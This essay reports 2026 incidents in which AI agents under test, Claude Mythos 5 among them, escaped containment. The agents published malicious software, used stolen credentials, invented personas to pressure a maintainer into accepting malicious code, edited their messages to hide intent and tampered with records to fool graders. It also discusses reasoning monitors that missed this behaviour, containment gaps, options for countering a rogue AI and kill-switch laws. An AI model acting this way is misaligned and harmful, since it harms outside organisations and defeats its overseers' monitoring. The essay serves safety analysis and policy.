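- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. The website carrying the software removed it automatically after about an hour.
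- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published this account, and neither had noticed anything.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while preparing records for the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic found some runs with internet access that it had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

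That result is only partly reassuring. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time, so finding all four doesn't rule out a fairly poor search. Anthropic had also looked for signs it already knew about.

The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's view of the models. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which it thought had reasonably believed they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that account and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself may have done so by luck, since it continued in most of the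 reruns.

One kind of automatic monitor reads an AI's written reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the three main incidents and found that they would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because its reasoning led them to treat the incidents as having no real consequences. Other monitors, designed to block harmful actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

### The British test

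The incident at the UK's AISI began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute was running a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of these runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

The agent was trying to solve the exercise. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's *Incident Report* states that its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

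AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was by far the fastest response of the three organisations, although the agent had been active for up to three days by then. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the exercise as it ran.

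AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of a sealed system. It had also asked for the developers' safety filters to be off. AISI had judged this an acceptable risk for earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on alert people instead of a technical barrier.

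When AISI published the report, it could not be certain at what point the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the software project.

### What the incidents say about containment

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time until the developer or tester noticed | Known harm |
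|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face | 12 days | Stolen credentials, code and private data |
| Anthropic, three incidents from April | Anthropic, in a search of old records | Up to about three months | Access to three organisations' systems and some of their data |
| Anthropic, January | Anthropic, in a later search | About seven months | Access to outside systems |
| AISI, July | AISI's security staff | Up to three days | None found |

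None of these organisations used the strictest kind of box. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection but shared a service with other computers. Anthropic's was connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI's intentionally. The incidents therefore show a lot about how people contained AIs in 2026, but very little about whether a superintelligence could get past an air gap, a slow line and a verified interface.

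The people running the tests were often wrong about their own containers. Anthropic's models had an open internet connection for months without the company noticing. Moon and Varshney's guarantee assumes that no such connection exists, because it depends on every effect passing through the verified interface. Developers also switch off safeguards in these tests to find out what a new model can do, so they run it with the least protection when they know least about it.

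A pessimist can point out that these models were easy to detect. They were trying to finish an exercise, and nothing suggests that they planned to stay free afterwards. OpenAI found that some models had tampered with their records to hide cheating, but mostly to fool the automatic graders, and none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. An AI determined to stay free would have a reason to target those logs and the people reading them. If careful companies need days or months to notice an AI that barely hides, a more capable one that does hide could go unnoticed for much longer. AISI reported in December that models are becoming harder to monitor, which adds to this concern.

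On an optimistic reading, people recovered every time. Hugging Face caught the intrusion, a website's automatic check removed the harmful software, and a volunteer turned down the malicious code, all without warning from the developers. Nobody has reported large-scale lasting damage. The records also survived, which let the companies reconstruct events months later. This was one of Babcock and colleagues' six requirements for a container, and may have been the most useful one here.

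Anthropic and AISI are also adding monitors that can block an action while a test is running. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and software that its customers use. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic drew "cautious optimism" from its first investigation but was noticeably more worried in its later assessment.

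Neither reading can account for escapes that nobody has noticed. The January incident, for example, went unnoticed until August. It is therefore safer to assume that the delays in the table come from the breaches that were easiest to find.

The recoveries are better evidence that today's models can be contained than that a superintelligence could be. Most of them depended on the AI making an attempt clumsy enough for an alert person or program to recognise, and on the AI still running where its developer could stop it. Neither would help much against an AI that had already moved to computers outside its developer's control.

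### An AI spread across the world's computers

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered that harder case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He looked for measures that could work everywhere and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. He examined three and found none of them reliable.

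The most drastic is an electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear weapons exploded in space would create a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a wire one centimetre long would pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which can destroy small components. But a metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and the same wire inside would pick up only 50 volts. Many large data centres might be fairly well protected. Nobody can find out how well without setting off a pulse.

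Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions,

with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would probably take this for the start of a nuclear war. The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people depend on, while an AI with backups and shielded machines might recover sooner than they did. Vermeer concludes that a pulse makes sense only if it hurts the AI more than it hurts humanity's ability to fight back, and thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold.

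A less violent option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and disconnecting the physical cables. All three would be difficult because engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail.

An AI could manage without the system for website names, because names exist for human convenience and it could store the numerical addresses instead. The system depends on 13 main servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American, so it looks easiest to disable. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would continue to work for about a day, because many other computers keep copies of the addresses.

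To disrupt internet routing, the American government would need to control nearly all the largest network operators at once, and most of them are probably abroad. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private networks and connections within each country would remain.

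A slower internet, like a slow connection out of a box, would do more to stop an AI from copying itself than to stop its copies from cooperating. If a shutdown cut a one-gigabit-per-second connection to 1% of its capacity, sending a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days instead of about two hours, which would give defenders more time.

Shutting down the internet would also leave every existing copy of the AI running. People would have to find and remove the copies without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to operate.

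Vermeer's last option is to use other AIs against the escaped one. One version would release programs, which he calls "digital vermin", that spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. The other would use a program to find and delete copies of the AI. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, although nobody has built them.

A hunter has the same problem Carlsmith found with AI guards. If its makers restrict it enough to control it, it may be too weak to beat an unrestricted AI, but if they don't, it may become a second escaped AI. An off switch for the vermin has a similar drawback, since the escaped AI could find and use it. But the hunter would have the advantage of running openly in large data centres, while the escaped AI would have to steal its computing power.

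Hugging Face's use of AI to investigate its intruder is an early and modest version of this approach. But the company had full access to the systems it was investigating, which were its own. A hunter would have to enter millions of computers without their owners' consent.

Vermeer suggests that governments might use the three options in layers, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and a pulse only if everything else fails. The order matters because the AI tools can't reach other computers once the internet is down, and a pulse could destroy the data centres they run in.

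The study excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a single data centre, and anything that countries would have to negotiate during the crisis. It therefore gives strong reasons not to rely on one government acting alone at the last minute. But countries that had agreed beforehand on whom to call, what to disconnect and who could order it might do considerably better, and Vermeer recommends such planning. His other main conclusion is that preventing an escape matters more when there is no good way to reverse it.

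### Planning for an emergency

A year before the incidents, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), found no consensus on the best warning signs that people were losing control of an AI, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

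OpenAI's decision on 27 June shows what can happen when there is no set threshold for stopping a test. Staff saw the alert and understood roughly what had caused it, but had to judge for themselves whether it was serious enough. A rule that any unexplained activity outside the test environment ends the run would have removed the need for that judgment, but it would also have interrupted many harmless runs.

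Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear procedures for raising an alarm and practise them regularly. They also recommend that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, consider requiring developers to report incidents, and protect employees who speak up. These remain recommendations, though OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face incident that it was centralising its incident response, which partly addresses the first.

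RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to know who or what was behind the attack. The real case in July raised the same problem on a small scale. Hugging Face knew within days that it was dealing with an AI, but it took until 20 July to connect the attack to OpenAI, which was willing to help. An AI working for a hostile state, or one that nobody admitted to having lost, could be much harder to trace.

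### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the US House that would require developers of the most powerful AIs to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

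According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model, and could fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company earning the minimum, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year of that revenue.

Semafor raised the objection that a clever AI might disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere before the switch is used. A developer's switch can't stop a copy on somebody else's computer. It would be useful before the AI makes such a copy, provided that the developer knows about every copy it is running. OpenAI's discovery of one more version on 29 July suggests that a legal duty to maintain and test the switch would serve a purpose.

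The bill would probably have done little to shorten the 2026 incidents, because no company refused to switch off its models. The delays came from not knowing, or not understanding, what the models were doing. Moran's other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in late June, would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). With such a law in force, other companies might have learned in June what OpenAI was seeing, but the law would not help with incidents that developers had not noticed.

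Neither measure is in force. The official record lists the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as introduced in the House. On 6 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it before the end of the year, in an interview summarised in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

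### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Union might use its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

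By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. As of 5 December these were still plans.

An investigation could force the companies to explain decisions that outsiders now know about mainly from the companies themselves. But the Commission may not have the power to do this. The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model once it was on sale but not during earlier testing, when all the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic took place.
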